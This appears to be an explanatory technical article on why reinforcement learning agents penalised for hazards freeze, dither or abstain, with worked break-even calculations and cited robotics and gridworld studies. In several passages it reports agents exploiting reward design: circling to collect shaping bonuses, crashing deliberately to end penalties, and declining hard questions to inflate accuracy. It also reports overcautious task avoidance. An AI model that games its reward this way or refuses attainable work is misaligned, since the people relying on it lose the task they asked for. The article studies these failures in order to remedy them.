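# Why reinforcement learning agents trained with hazard penalties freeze before they learn to act

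## Hazard penalties and the behaviours called freezing, dithering and refusing

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. A hazard penalty is an amount the designer subtracts from the agent's reward when it does something dangerous or wrong. Such penalties sometimes stop an agent from attempting its task. In *Light-Loco-Parkour*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid robot to cross stepping stones and narrow beams, and found that a robot learning from scratch tends to halt in front of the obstacle to avoid falling. The robot never crossed when its main reward was for matching a commanded velocity, but it learned to cross when they added a bonus for keeping roughly to the commanded speed.

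Other agents reach a similar standstill but recover without any change to the reward. An overcautious phase is a period of training in which an agent avoids its task more than its attainable skill warrants. The phase is transient only if the agent later recovers, which is hard to predict from watching the agent while it is inactive.

### The learning loop

At each time step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. The policy is the rule that links states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. Most training is divided into episodes. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, fails or runs out of time, and the simulator then starts a new one. Engineers save copies of the agent during training, called checkpoints.

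What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards from the present step onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that when γ is 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17, so discounting favours speed. Discounting also weighs a near hazard more heavily than a distant goal. At the same γ, a fall two steps ahead counts at 98 per cent of its penalty, while a goal a hundred steps ahead counts at 37 per cent of its reward.

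Most methods train an agent to predict the total future reward from a state or an action. This prediction is called a value estimate, and the critic is the part of the learning system that produces it. During training, the method makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the critic predicted, so a poor critic misdirects the policy. Chen and colleagues gave their critic information that the robot lacks, such as scans of the ground under its feet, to make the estimates more accurate.

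Exploration means trying actions whose value the agent does not yet know. The usual example is a gambler facing several slot machines, who has to try each one to find out which pays best. In a task with hazards, some of the actions the agent tries lead to falls or collisions.

### Penalties and limits

The simplest way to discourage a hazard is to replace the reward r at each step with

r − λc

where c is the hazard cost (in the plainest case 1 when a failure occurs and 0 otherwise) and λ is the penalty weight. To make tasks comparable, it helps to state λ against a reward of 1 for success: a λ of 3 then means that one failure cancels three successes.

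A penalty's effect depends on the rest of the reward and on what ends an episode. The robot arm in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) has to reach a target among pillars, under a reward with eight terms. One term subtracts 0.2 for every step that the tip of the arm spends inside a pillar, so longer collisions are penalised more. In preliminary runs, a collision also ended the episode, and an agent trained without the paper's graded penalty for nearness to obstacles ended up colliding 100 per cent of the time. This is probably because most steps in the task carry a negative reward, so the agent loses less in total if it crashes early.

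The same rule had the opposite result in *IMAGINE* (2026), a simulator in which several agents explore indoor spaces together. Its developers hoped to improve navigation by ending the episode and subtracting 3 points when there was a collision, but the agents learned to stay still.

The other common formulation keeps reward and hazard cost apart. The agent has to

maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d

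where E denotes an average over many episodes and d is the cost limit, the amount of hazard cost that the method allows per episode. Many tasks set the limit as a plain sum over the episode, without discounting, as *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) points out, and the limit means something only on the scale on which one counts the costs. Nor does it forbid any particular accident. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes the guarantee as statistical: single violations can happen as long as the average stays under the threshold.

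A tight cost limit can have the same effect as a heavy penalty. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated hand to turn a pen to a target orientation. Dropping the pen was the only failure, and it could happen at most once per episode, so the limit was, ignoring discounting, the share of episodes in which the hand could drop it. At a limit of 0.01, or about one drop in a hundred episodes, the agent learned nothing about the task and settled into not moving. The main experiments on this task used a limit of 0.1. Tight limits can act like heavy penalties because many constrained methods enforce the limit through a penalty weight, called the multiplier, which rises while cost exceeds the limit and falls while cost is below it.

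### How to measure inaction

Freezing means staying in place, or choosing a null action, when the task requires movement. The definition needs a threshold of distance and time. *X-NavDP* (2026), a method for training one navigation policy across several robot bodies, penalises a robot that moves less than 0.2 metres within six seconds and ends the episode after twelve seconds of immobility.

Dithering means moving back and forth among a few safe states without progress. Mani and colleagues observed it in Island Navigation, a grid world in which the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into the water. The only actions are left, right, up and down, so the agent cannot stand still even if that would suit it best. One of their agents oscillated between two or three cells near the start until the limit of 100 steps cut the episode off. A measure of distance travelled would have registered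 a busy agent; a count of the different cells it entered would have exposed the problem. (Some authors use "dithering" for the random noise that a training method adds to actions for the sake of exploration, which is a different thing.)

Abstention is a language model's choice not to answer a question. The prompt corresponds to the state, the response to the action, and a wrong answer to the hazard. There is no distance to cover, so the main measure is the attempt rate, the share of prompts that the model tries to answer. Accuracy on the questions it answers should be reported separately, because a model can raise that figure by declining hard questions. "Refusing" is a broader term that also covers turning down requests the developers want the model to turn down, which is not a sign of overcaution.

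| Behaviour | Attempt rate | Distance covered | States visited | Episodes that time out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing | Near zero | Near zero | One or very few | Most, unless a rule ends them earlier |
| Dithering | Near zero | Can be large | Few, each many times | Most |
| Abstention | Low | Does not apply | Does not apply | None: the refusal ends the exchange |

For a robot, too, the attempt rate is the share of episodes in which it tries the task, and whoever measures it has to define what counts as trying, such as placing a foot on the first stone. The measurement also has to cover the whole episode. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) describes robots that had a fixed time to reach a target, with a reward at the end and penalties that were larger while walking. They learned to wait until the last moment and then run. Such a robot sets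 out for its target every time, but halfway through the episode it looks the same as a frozen one.

A low hazard cost on its own is little evidence of skill. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that some methods in its comparison kept costs down by remaining in safe but unproductive regions and not completing the task. Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) report an extreme example in *HASARD*, a set of test tasks built on the video game Doom. In one task, Remedy Rush, the agent collects health items and has to avoid poisonous ones. On the hardest level, an agent that ignored costs earned a reward of 53.16 at a cost of 68.27. An agent trained by the same algorithm, but with costs treated as negative rewards, earned 0.01 at a cost of 0.02. These results are consistent with an agent that hardly moves, although only a record of its positions could confirm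 this. Its hazard exposure, meaning how often it reached a situation in which failure was possible, must have been tiny, so its low cost is almost no evidence that it could avoid hazards skilfully.

Freezing can also be measured without running new episodes. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) defines a behaviour as a number computed from a policy, such as the average probability of braking across a fixed set of situations. For freezing, the number could be the average probability of the null action across a fixed set of views from the edge of the hazard. Because the situations stay the same, the figure can be compared across checkpoints. Rachum and colleagues note that a policy may respond arbitrarily to situations it never visits, which for a frozen agent include everything on the far side of the edge.

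### Four conditions that look the same

Suppose a robot at one checkpoint stands at the edge of a gap, episode after episode. We can tell from the measurements above that it is freezing, but not why, because at least four conditions would produce the same record.

Caution may remain the right choice even after further training. This happens when even the best policy that training could produce would fall so often, or be penalised so heavily for each fall, that standing still earns more. Similarly, further training should not stop a language model from declining a question that nobody could answer.

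Alternatively, halting is the better choice only while the robot is unskilled. It would fall in most attempts to cross today, but with practice it would fall rarely enough for crossing to score better than halting. This counts as overcaution because the robot is judged against the skill it could attain. This case is awkward for a designer because the robot has to practise crossing, which currently scores badly, in order to improve.

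The robot may also be cautious only because its critic underestimates the value of trying to cross. In that case, the robot would already succeed often enough to make the attempt worthwhile. Making it try and counting the falls would reveal the error, because its results would be better than the critic predicted.

A robot may also stand still because it has never found the movement, rather than because it is avoiding anything. *Curriculum-Based Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Jumping* (2024) reports that a four-legged robot trained directly on long jumps converged early on standing. It managed the long jump when it first learned to jump on the spot and then to jump forwards. Removing a hazard penalty would not help a robot that cannot jump, but a robot that was only avoiding a fall should start trying.

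The jumping result also shows that one can find out what skill is attainable by getting another training run to attain it. Tomilin and colleagues did this with two agents in Remedy Rush. One spent 300 million steps on the hardest level and reached a reward of 6.65. The other divided the same total equally among the three levels, from easy to hard, and reached 18.82, with a somewhat higher cost (4.90 against 3.89). They credit the easier levels with preventing overly cautious behaviour, but also with easing exploration and building skills that direct training fails to develop. The comparison therefore proves that the first agent was well short of what it could have learned, but not how much of the shortfall was due to caution and how much to inability.

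### When a phase counts as transient

An overcautious phase can be called transient only if attempts fall and later rise within the same training run. Two separate runs, one timid and one competent, show only that both outcomes are possible. Success has to rise along with attempts, since an agent that merely becomes reckless has not recovered. An early fall in attempts does not by itself show overcaution, because an untrained agent blunders into hazards at random and some decline from that level is ordinary learning. The low stretch counts as overcautious only if the agent later attempts more and does better as a result.

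Tomilin and colleagues recorded a sequence of this kind by mapping where an agent went in Remedy Rush, on the easiest level, over 100 million steps. At first the agent wandered at random and bumped into walls. It then covered the map greedily, with high rewards and high costs, before limiting its movements to bring the cost under the threshold. By the end it was earning high rewards while staying under the threshold. The maps are qualitative evidence, with no count of attempts. The training method also adjusted the penalty weight throughout, so the return to high rewards may be partly due to changes in that weight.

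In a driving experiment by Rachum and colleagues, the reward stayed fixed at minus 1 for a collision, up to 0.4 per step for speed and up to 0.1 for keeping to the right. In the first million steps the car learned to slow down and stay in the rightmost lane, and survival rose from 0.04 to 0.37. By four million steps survival had reached 0.85. From then on the car learned to speed up, and it collided more often, but the reward it gained from speed exceeded the added collision penalties. Its caution receded while the collision penalty stayed the same. However, this is one run, which the experimenters had deliberately slowed down, and driving slowly on a highway is a mild form of caution compared with a robot that will not move.

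The dithering agent of Mani and colleagues fails the test because it explored at first, then narrowed its range to those few cells, and had not recovered when training ended. The humanoid at the stepping stones also fails, because it crossed only after its designers changed the reward. That is evidence for the remedy, but it doesn't show what a longer run under the old reward would have done. The designers say only that the robot never crossed under that reward. A run that stops in the middle of the low stretch also can't show whether the agent would have recovered.

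Researchers offer three explanations of why agents enter such a phase, and each implies a different way out of it. The reward function may give doing nothing a higher expected return than acting, given how often the agent currently fails. The agent's value estimates may be too low, so that it passes up attempts with a higher expected return than doing nothing. Or the agent may have stopped gathering the experience it needs to improve its skill and its estimates.

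## When doing nothing scores better than trying

Consider a robot at the edge of a gap that can either wait or try to cross. A crossing pays 1, a fall costs λ, waiting pays 0, and an attempt ends in a fall with probability f. The expected reward for trying is

(1 − f) − λf

which is above zero only while f is below

f* = 1/(1 + λ)

The break-even failure rate is the chance of failure per attempt at which trying and doing nothing have equal expected reward. With a reward of 1 for crossing and a penalty of λ = 10 for falling, it is 9.1 per cent. A beginner robot that falls in 30 per cent of its attempts has an expected reward of 0.7 − 3 = −2.3 per attempt, so it should wait. Once it is skilled enough to fall in only 2 per cent, its expected reward is 0.98 − 0.2 = +0.78, and it should cross.

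| Penalty weight λ | Break-even failure rate | Beginner's expected reward (falls 30%) | Skilled robot's expected reward (falls 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | +0.40 | +0.96 |
| 3 | 25% | −0.20 | +0.92 |
| 10 | 9.1% | −2.30 | +0.78 |
| 49 | 2.0% | −14.00 | 0 |
| 100 | 1.0% | −29.30 | −1.02 |

The same threshold applies to a language model deciding whether to answer a question.

A designer can also start from the risk that people would accept, f*, and set the penalty to λ = (1 − f*)/f*. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) checked published reward functions for self-driving cars in much this way in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They compared a trip that reaches its destination, a trip that crashes halfway and a car that stays parked, and calculated how often a car could crash before driving scored no better than parking. Under seven of the nine reward functions they could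 evaluate, even crashing halfway scored higher than staying parked. Under the strictest of the nine, driving would still score higher than parking at about 2,000 times the crash rate they roughly estimated for a drunk American aged 16 or 17.

One defence of such lenient penalties is that realistic ones would stop the car from learning. If people would accept one crash in 10,000 trips, λ would be 9,999, and a car that had already improved to one crash in 100 trips would expect about −99 per trip. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that a heavy penalty can leave training stuck in a "conservative local optimum of not moving", but they hold that the reward function should still express the risk people really accept. They would help the learner in other ways, such as giving it a good starting policy or starting with a small collision weight and raising it to its true value.

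### Early penalties and late rewards

A robot usually falls near the start of a crossing but collects its reward only at the end. If the fall comes at step 5 and the goal is 20 steps away, trying is worth

(1 − f)γ²⁰ − λfγ⁵

and the break-even failure rate becomes 1/(1 + λγ⁻¹⁵). At γ = 0.9 the fall counts at 59 per cent of its penalty and the goal at only 12 per cent of its reward. A λ of 10 then has the effect of a λ of 49, and the break-even rate drops from 9.1 to about 2.0 per cent. The skilled robot, which falls in 2 per cent of its attempts, now expects almost exactly nothing from crossing. Waiting loses no value through discounting because it was worth 0 to begin with.

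The size of the effect depends on γ and on the number of steps between the possible fall and the goal. With γ = 0.99, the break-even rate in the same example is 7.9 per cent, not far below the undiscounted figure. With γ = 0.9 and a goal 50 steps away, it is under 0.1 per cent. A designer who lowers γ to speed up learning can therefore make the agent more likely to do nothing, even if the penalty stays the same.

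Discounting has the opposite effect when the harm comes long after the mistake. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, describe a robot on a shelf that, once over the ledge, falls for a fixed time before it breaks. The reward is positive during the fall, so only the penalty at the bottom gives the robot a reason to stay on the shelf. With their settings, the smallest penalty that keeps it there is about 4.4 if the fall lasts one unit of time and about 39 if it lasts three. They advise penalising the earliest state from which failure is certain, which here is when the robot crosses the ledge. This should also help prevent freezing, because a penalty large enough to make up for a long delay would be far too heavy for failures that follow at once.

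### Two ways for waiting to be optimal

Waiting is the global optimum if no other policy has a higher expected return. It is a local optimum if it beats only the policies that differ slightly from it.

In the crossing example, waiting is the global optimum if training can never get the failure rate below break-even. For instance, if gusts of wind keep the failure rate at 5 per cent or more, waiting is the best policy for any λ above 19. In that case, a designer who wanted the agent to cross has chosen the wrong reward.

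This cannot happen if the robot can learn to avoid failure. Massiani and colleagues prove that in a deterministic system, where the same action in the same state always has the same result, some finite penalty is enough to make the best policy safe. The proof also assumes an upper limit on the time between the point of no return and the failure. Larger penalties don't make the best policy worse, because it never incurs them. Where random disturbances make some failures unavoidable, they expect penalties to make the best policy worse at its task. They also warn that a very large penalty can hamper exploration even in the deterministic case, because their theorem covers the best policy, not how an agent learns it.

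Waiting is only a local optimum when the robot could become good enough but is not good enough yet. Let q be the probability that it tries to cross. Its expected reward per episode is

J = q[1 − (1 + λ)f]

With λ = 10 and f = 30 per cent, a robot that tries half the time has an expected reward of −1.15. Learning to fall less, with f = 20 per cent, would raise this to −0.60, while trying less often, with q = 0.1, would raise it to −0.23. Once the robot is at q = 0.1, the same reduction in falls raises its expected reward only from −0.23 to −0.12, and at q = 0 it makes no difference. A training method that follows small improvements can therefore lead the robot to stop trying, even though a policy with an expected reward of +0.78 exists.

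Practice would be worthwhile in this example. If the failure rate fell steadily from 30 per cent to break-even over 1,000 attempts, the robot would lose about 1,150 units of reward in total, and about 1,500 skilled crossings would make up for that. But the agent maximises the return from a single episode, which doesn't include what an attempt contributes to later episodes.

Under a fixed reward, freezing can be a temporary phase only if waiting is a local optimum rather than the global one. If waiting is the global optimum, an agent that goes back to crossing lowers its own return, and a method that works properly would not keep it crossing. If waiting is only a local optimum, the agent can start crossing again once its failure rate drops below break-even. This might happen through occasional random attempts, or because practice on easier ground also improves its balance on the crossing,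 but it might never happen.

To find out whether an idle agent has reached a global or merely a local optimum, one can score a skilled policy from another source under the same penalised reward. The Remedy Rush results of Tomilin and colleagues allow a rough version of this test. Ignoring discounting, the agent trained on all three levels outscores the agent that was trained with costs as negative rewards and earned almost nothing, provided the penalty is below about 3.85 per unit of cost. If the penalty was in that range, doing next to nothing was not the best policy available.

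Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Imagined Potential Games*, describe a similar case. They trained a simulated robot to get past others in a hallway so narrow that only one can pass at a time. When the collision penalty was too high, the robot kept out of a wide zone around every obstacle. That zone covered the whole hallway, so the robot did not enter and could not reach its goal on the far side. Safe passage was possible, since their planning algorithm, which computes routes instead of learning them, got the simulated agents through in all 20 trials. This suggests that the robot was stuck in a local optimum, although they give neither the size of the penalty nor training curves for the robot trained with the high penalty.

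### Guidance that leaves the best policy unchanged

Designers often add extra rewards to guide a learner, a practice called reward shaping, but this can go wrong. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives the example of a bicycle rider who loses 1 point for each step and gains 100 for reaching the goal. If the rider also gains 3 points for every step in the right direction, riding in circles earns more than arriving, because each lap collects the bonus again and there is no extra deduction for riding away from the goal. Klassen cites a 1998 experiment in which a simulated bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

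Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s, and adds to the reward for moving from s to s′ the amount

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A step to a state of higher potential typically earns a bonus, and a step back costs about as much. Over an episode of N steps, all the intermediate potentials cancel and the discounted total is

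γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is 0 where the episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This depends on the starting state and not on anything the agent does, so every policy gains or loses the same amount and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal in some task, unless one assumes more about the task. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant is harmless too.)

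The condition on the final state is easy to overlook. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that the guarantee fails when episodes can end in states with arbitrary potential. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, add that the potential must also be 0 when an episode ends because time has run out. Suppose a designer sets the potential to 0 at the start and 0.5 at the edge of the gap, but forgets to set it to 0 when time runs out. Without discounting, a robot that walks to the edge and waits there keeps 0.5, so the shaping rewards it for freezing. With λ = 10, crossing then beats waiting only if the robot falls in fewer than 4.5 per cent of its attempts, half the original break-even rate.

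An ordinary hazard penalty is not potential-based. To write it as a potential, a designer would give the fallen state a potential of about −λ, and a robot that got up again would then get the penalty back. If the fall ended the episode, the potential there would have to be 0, so there would be no penalty at all. Because the agent never gets an ordinary hazard penalty back, the penalty changes which policies score best. Designers usually want that change, but no theorem guarantees that the new best policy still attempts the task.

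Designers of driving agents also rarely sought a guarantee that their other added rewards would leave the best policy unchanged. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications, 13 of which clearly used shaping, such as penalties for lane changes. They examined eight of these in detail, and none discussed whether shaping changed the best policy.

Potential-based shaping also fails to make trying worthwhile for the beginner at the gap. Klassen notes that it shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount, whichever policy the agent follows. The beginner's attempt is therefore still worth 2.3 less than waiting, and the break-even rate stays the same.

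What shaping can change is the course of learning, and the theorem gives no assurance that it will change it for the better. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that an agent with shaping learns in the same way as one without it whose initial value estimates include the potential. Shaping is thus a different starting point for the same problem. (Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, states the classical guarantee for potentials that stay fixed. According to Müller and Kudenko, it also holds for potentials that change during training, but Wiewiora's equivalence does not.)

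Müller and Kudenko tested how much an agent's initial value estimates matter on a 25-by-25 grid, where the agent had to travel between opposite corners. As the potential, they used the true value of each cell under the best policy, which is the best possible guidance. Agents whose estimates began at −1 or 1 still had not converged after 100,000 training steps. An agent that began at 0 learned quickly but took much longer to become steady, and starting at 0.01 solved that problem. According to lecture notes from Brown University (2024), a poor potential can slow learning and can waste exploration, even though the best policy stays the same.

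### When failing early pays

Freezing is attractive because waiting carries no penalty, so an obvious remedy is to penalize each time step. Suppose the robot at the gap loses 0.05 per step, the episode lasts at most 100 steps, and there is no discounting. Waiting to the end now scores −5. A successful crossing takes 20 steps and scores 1 − 1 = 0, and a fall at step 5 with λ = 10 scores −10.25. The break-even failure rate rises from 9.1 to 49 per cent, so the beginner, which fails 30 per cent of the time, should now try to cross.

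The charge also gives the robot a reason to fall. If λ were 3 instead of 10, a fall at step 5 would score −3.25, which is better than −5. A robot that cannot cross would then do best to step into the gap and end the episode. The same holds for any λ below 4.75.

Sun and colleagues encountered this problem in the same hallway. They rewarded progress towards the goal and penalized energy use, so a robot that backed up to let another pass received a run of negative rewards. When the collision penalty was too small, the robot learned to crash to avoid them. They fixed this by guaranteeing a reward of at least 0.01 for every step the robot stayed alive. This minimum removes the incentive to crash, but it also rewards standing still, so it has to remain small relative to the reward for reaching the goal.

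The researchers trained a robot with that reward at a T-shaped junction for a million steps. It grew more aggressive as training went on, apparently because it learned that the others would give way. A robot can evidently become less cautious without a change in the reward, although the researchers show this only through example trajectories and do not report that the robot ever froze.

Massiani and colleagues calculated that the penalty needed for safety depends strongly on the other rewards. In one example, a satellite has to hold its orbit without crashing or drifting out of range. If the only reward is for reaching the right orbit, any failure penalty above zero makes the value function safe. When they instead subtracted reward for high speed and thruster use, the smallest sufficient failure penalty was 136. These deductions lowered the value of staying safe, so failure had to be penalized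 much more heavily.

### Computing the smallest sufficient penalty

In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) tried to derive the right penalty from the properties of the task. They start with a chain of four states in which every step has a penalty of 1. In the version without randomness, the goal is two steps away and an unsafe state is one step away. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is no larger than for any other step, the best policy goes there at once, because that ends the episode with a total penalty of 1 instead of 2. The safe route is better only if the penalty for entering the unsafe state is greater than 2.

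For the general case they define the Minmax penalty, which is the reward the agent should receive in an unsafe state:

R̄ = min{R_min, (R_min − R_max) · D/C}

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards for a single step. D, the diameter, is the longest expected length of an episode, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to end it. C, the controllability, measures how much the agent's choices affect its safety. Each pair of policies has a state in which their chances of a safe ending differ most, and C is the smallest such difference over all pairs. C is 1 in a deterministic task and approaches 0 as outcomes become more random. In the chain without randomness, D is 2 and C is 1, so the formula gives −2, the correct value.

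Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that any reward below R̄ makes the best policy as safe as possible, whatever the other rewards. They also state that any reward above R̄ makes the best policy unsafe, but this is doubtful because a smaller penalty that left out D was enough in some random versions of their own chain. The formula is therefore better read as giving a penalty that is large enough, but not necessarily the smallest one that works.

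Since D and C are hard to measure, their algorithm uses the critic's value estimates instead. Throughout training, it sets the penalty to the lowest estimate so far minus the highest. They tested this on a small grid with a goal, a wall and a lava cell next to the agent's starting position. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for each step. With probability 0.25 (the slip probability), a random action replaced the agent's choice. They compared fixed rewards for entering the lava from −5 to 0, over 10,000 episodes and 70 runs. Small penalties produced unsafe policies, large ones slowed learning, and the learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. The slower learning is consistent with an overcautious phase, but it could equally come from longer detours around the lava, since they did not measure how often agents headed for the goal.

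Without slips, a fairly small learned penalty kept failures to a minimum. As the slip probability rose, the algorithm learned larger penalties and the agent took longer, safer routes, but it still fell into the lava more often because the agent started right beside it.

A larger penalty does not always make an agent freeze. In a harder task, a simulated robot had to reach a goal among obstacles, and any collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. A standard learning method and two methods with a cost limit of 0 all learned short, risky routes. When the standard method used a learned penalty, the robot collided far less often and still reached the goal, although its returns were lower.

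The theory behind *ROSARL* does not cover freezing, however. It assumes that a policy which never ends the episode has an infinitely bad return, so waiting forever can never be the best policy. When a robot can wait without penalty, more randomness raises the penalty the formula gives but lowers the penalty above which waiting is best. With the lava grid's rewards, a diameter of 20 and a controllability of 0.5, the formula gives a penalty of 44. But if the robot will fall in at least 5 per cent of its attempts however well it trains, any penalty above 19 makes waiting its best policy.

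## How early failures lower value estimates

A robot at the edge of a gap has no direct measure of how likely it is to fall, so it acts on its critic's estimate of what an attempt is worth. Falls early in training lower that estimate. The low estimate may be correct, like the −2.3 that a beginner should expect at a penalty weight of 10, and it will then rise as the robot's skill improves, provided the robot keeps trying. But the estimate may also be too low, which can stop a robot from attempting a gap even when it already crosses well enough to make the attempt worthwhile.

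### A low estimate that is right

The standard illustration is cliff walking, an exercise from Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. Gymnasium's software version, *Cliff Walking*, uses a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, the goal is in the bottom right corner, and the ten cells between them are a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, except a step onto the cliff, which gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The shortest safe route runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 steps, while a route along the top row takes 17.

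During training the agent takes a random action 10 per cent of the time, and some of these actions make it fall. Two classic learning methods, Q-learning and SARSA, respond differently to the falls. Both move the estimate for an action towards the reward it brought plus an estimate for what comes next. Q-learning uses the highest estimate among the next actions, as if the agent would never act randomly again, while SARSA uses the estimate for the action the agent actually takes next, even if that action is random. Q-learning therefore learns the path along the edge, where a random action can make the agent fall. SARSA learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid and earns more reward per episode during training.

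SARSA's detour makes sense for an agent that behaves this way. A quarter of the random actions point down, so each step along the edge carries a 2.5 per cent risk of falling, or about 22 per cent over ten cells. At 100 points a fall, the agent loses an average of about 22 points per trip to falls along the edge, while the top row takes 4 extra steps. If the agent took random actions only 0.1 per cent of the time, it would lose about 0.25 points per trip to falls, which is less than it would lose by taking any detour. When the designer gradually reduces how often the agent acts randomly, SARSA's estimates for the edge rise and it ends up on the shortest path too. According to the online textbook ArtInt, SARSA's values in a similar exercise with 20 per cent exploration are also lower than Q-learning's, and the policy it finds would change if the agent explored less.

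The value estimates near the cliff were accurate for an agent that sometimes steps at random, and they rose when it took fewer random steps. A beginner robot's lack of skill lowers its estimates in the same way, but while a designer can switch off random steps, the robot can only gain skill through practice.

A correct estimate can also go out of date. Suppose the robot stops trying to cross when its estimate is −2.3, then improves its balance on easier ground until it would fall in only 2 per cent of attempts. Crossing is now worth +0.78, but the critic's estimate is still −2.3 because the robot has made no new attempts at the gap.

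### What a single fall does to an estimate

In the simplest kind of critic, each attempt moves the estimate V a fraction α of the way towards the result G:

V ← V + α(G − V)

The fraction α is the learning rate. With α = 0.1, a starting estimate of 0 and λ = 10, one fall lowers the estimate to −1. Each success then closes a tenth of the distance to +1, so the first two raise the estimate to −0.8 and −0.62. It takes seven successes in a row to bring it above 0. A robot that falls in only 2 per cent of its attempts would succeed seven times in a row 87 per cent of the time. But a greedy agent, one that always takes the action with the highest estimate, makes none of those attempts, because waiting has an estimate of 0, which is higher than −1.

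An unlucky first attempt is not the only way to get there:

| Successes before the fall | Learning rate | Estimate just before | Estimate just after | Successes needed to get back above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | −1.00 | 7 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.65 | −0.41 | 4 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.99 | −0.10 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0 | −0.10 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | −0.01 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.39 | +0.29 | None |

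At a learning rate of 0.1, any fall takes the estimate below 0, however many successes came before it, because the estimate can never exceed 1 and a fall multiplies it by 0.9 and subtracts 1. The same happens whenever α is greater than 1/(1 + λ), which is also the break-even failure rate. A greedy robot that falls in 2 per cent of its attempts would stop trying permanently at its first fall, which comes on average at the fiftieth attempt, although one more success might have been enough to correct the estimate. A lower learning rate protects a robot with a long record of success but does not help a beginner, which then needs ten successes instead of seven to recover from a fall.

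### How the penalty reaches other states

Most critics update their estimates during an episode, moving the estimate for each state towards the next reward plus the estimate for the next state, a technique called bootstrapping. Suppose the estimates at the edge are −1 for crossing and 0 for waiting, and the robot still tries to cross half the time. The edge is then worth −0.5 on average, and the estimates for the ground leading up to it sink towards −0.5 as well. The robot may stop approaching the gap at all. Q-learning is less exposed to this because it passes back only the best available estimate, which here is 0. Likewise, in the ArtInt exercise, actions with an estimate of 0 were available, so Q-learning did not pass back the values of −1 that SARSA would have.

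Bootstrapping also lets small mistakes accumulate. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, showed that a critic trained this way estimates the future rewards minus all the future errors that its updates leave behind:

Q(s, a) = E[Σ γⁱ(rᵢ − δᵢ)]

Here δᵢ is the error left over at step i. If γ is 0.99 and every step in a long task leaves an error of 0.01 in the same direction, the estimate is off by about 1, the full reward for a crossing. The errors can be positive or negative, and Fujimoto and colleagues were mainly worried about overestimates.

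A neural network also spreads a penalty to states that did not lead to it. In a table with a separate entry for every state, a fall would change only the entries for states on the way to it. A network computes all its estimates from shared weights, so an update that lowers the value of the edge of a gap can also lower the value of a harmless kerb that looks similar. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that each update reduces the error only on a small batch of recorded steps, with no guarantee about the error on other steps. In the Island Navigation task, the agent that Mani and colleagues trained learned uniformly low estimates for risky and safe cells.

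Shared weights can also erase a penalty. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) describes agents that learn to avoid a catastrophe and later drift back into it. These agents learn from a replay buffer, a store of past experience. Once an agent avoids the catastrophe, new experience pushes the old failures out of the buffer, and the network's value estimates for the states where it failed rise again. Large negative rewards did not prevent this. An agent may therefore stop being overcautious without having learned anything about the hazard.

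Lipton and colleagues countered the forgetting with a second network, trained on a permanent store of dangerous states, that predicts how likely a catastrophe is within a few steps. They subtract this probability, times a weight λ, from the learning target. They found training more stable when they raised λ from 0 over many episodes. They also proved that the agent's average reward falls by at most λε, where ε is the probability that the best policy is in a dangerous state. But this bound is useful only if ε is small. A robot that crosses gaps, for example, has to spend part of its time next to a drop. If it spends a quarter of its time there and λ is 10, the bound allows a loss of 2.5 per step, which rules out nothing in a task where the reward is at most 1 per step.

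### The weight of early data

A network does not always learn from later successes, even though they should outweigh an early fall. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) defines primacy bias as a tendency to overfit early experiences in a way that damages the rest of the learning process. Overfitting means matching a few examples so closely that the network does poorly on everything else.

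In their most extreme experiment, Nikishin and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to run. They collected 100 data points, updated the agent 100,000 times on those alone, and then resumed normal training. After almost a million further steps, the agent had still not recovered. Nobody trains an agent like that in practice, but an agent that made nine updates per step, instead of the usual one, also performed poorly on the same task. When they gave everything this second agent had recorded to a newly initialised copy, the copy improved rapidly and came close to the best possible performance. The original agent's network had therefore become unable to use experience that was good enough to learn from.

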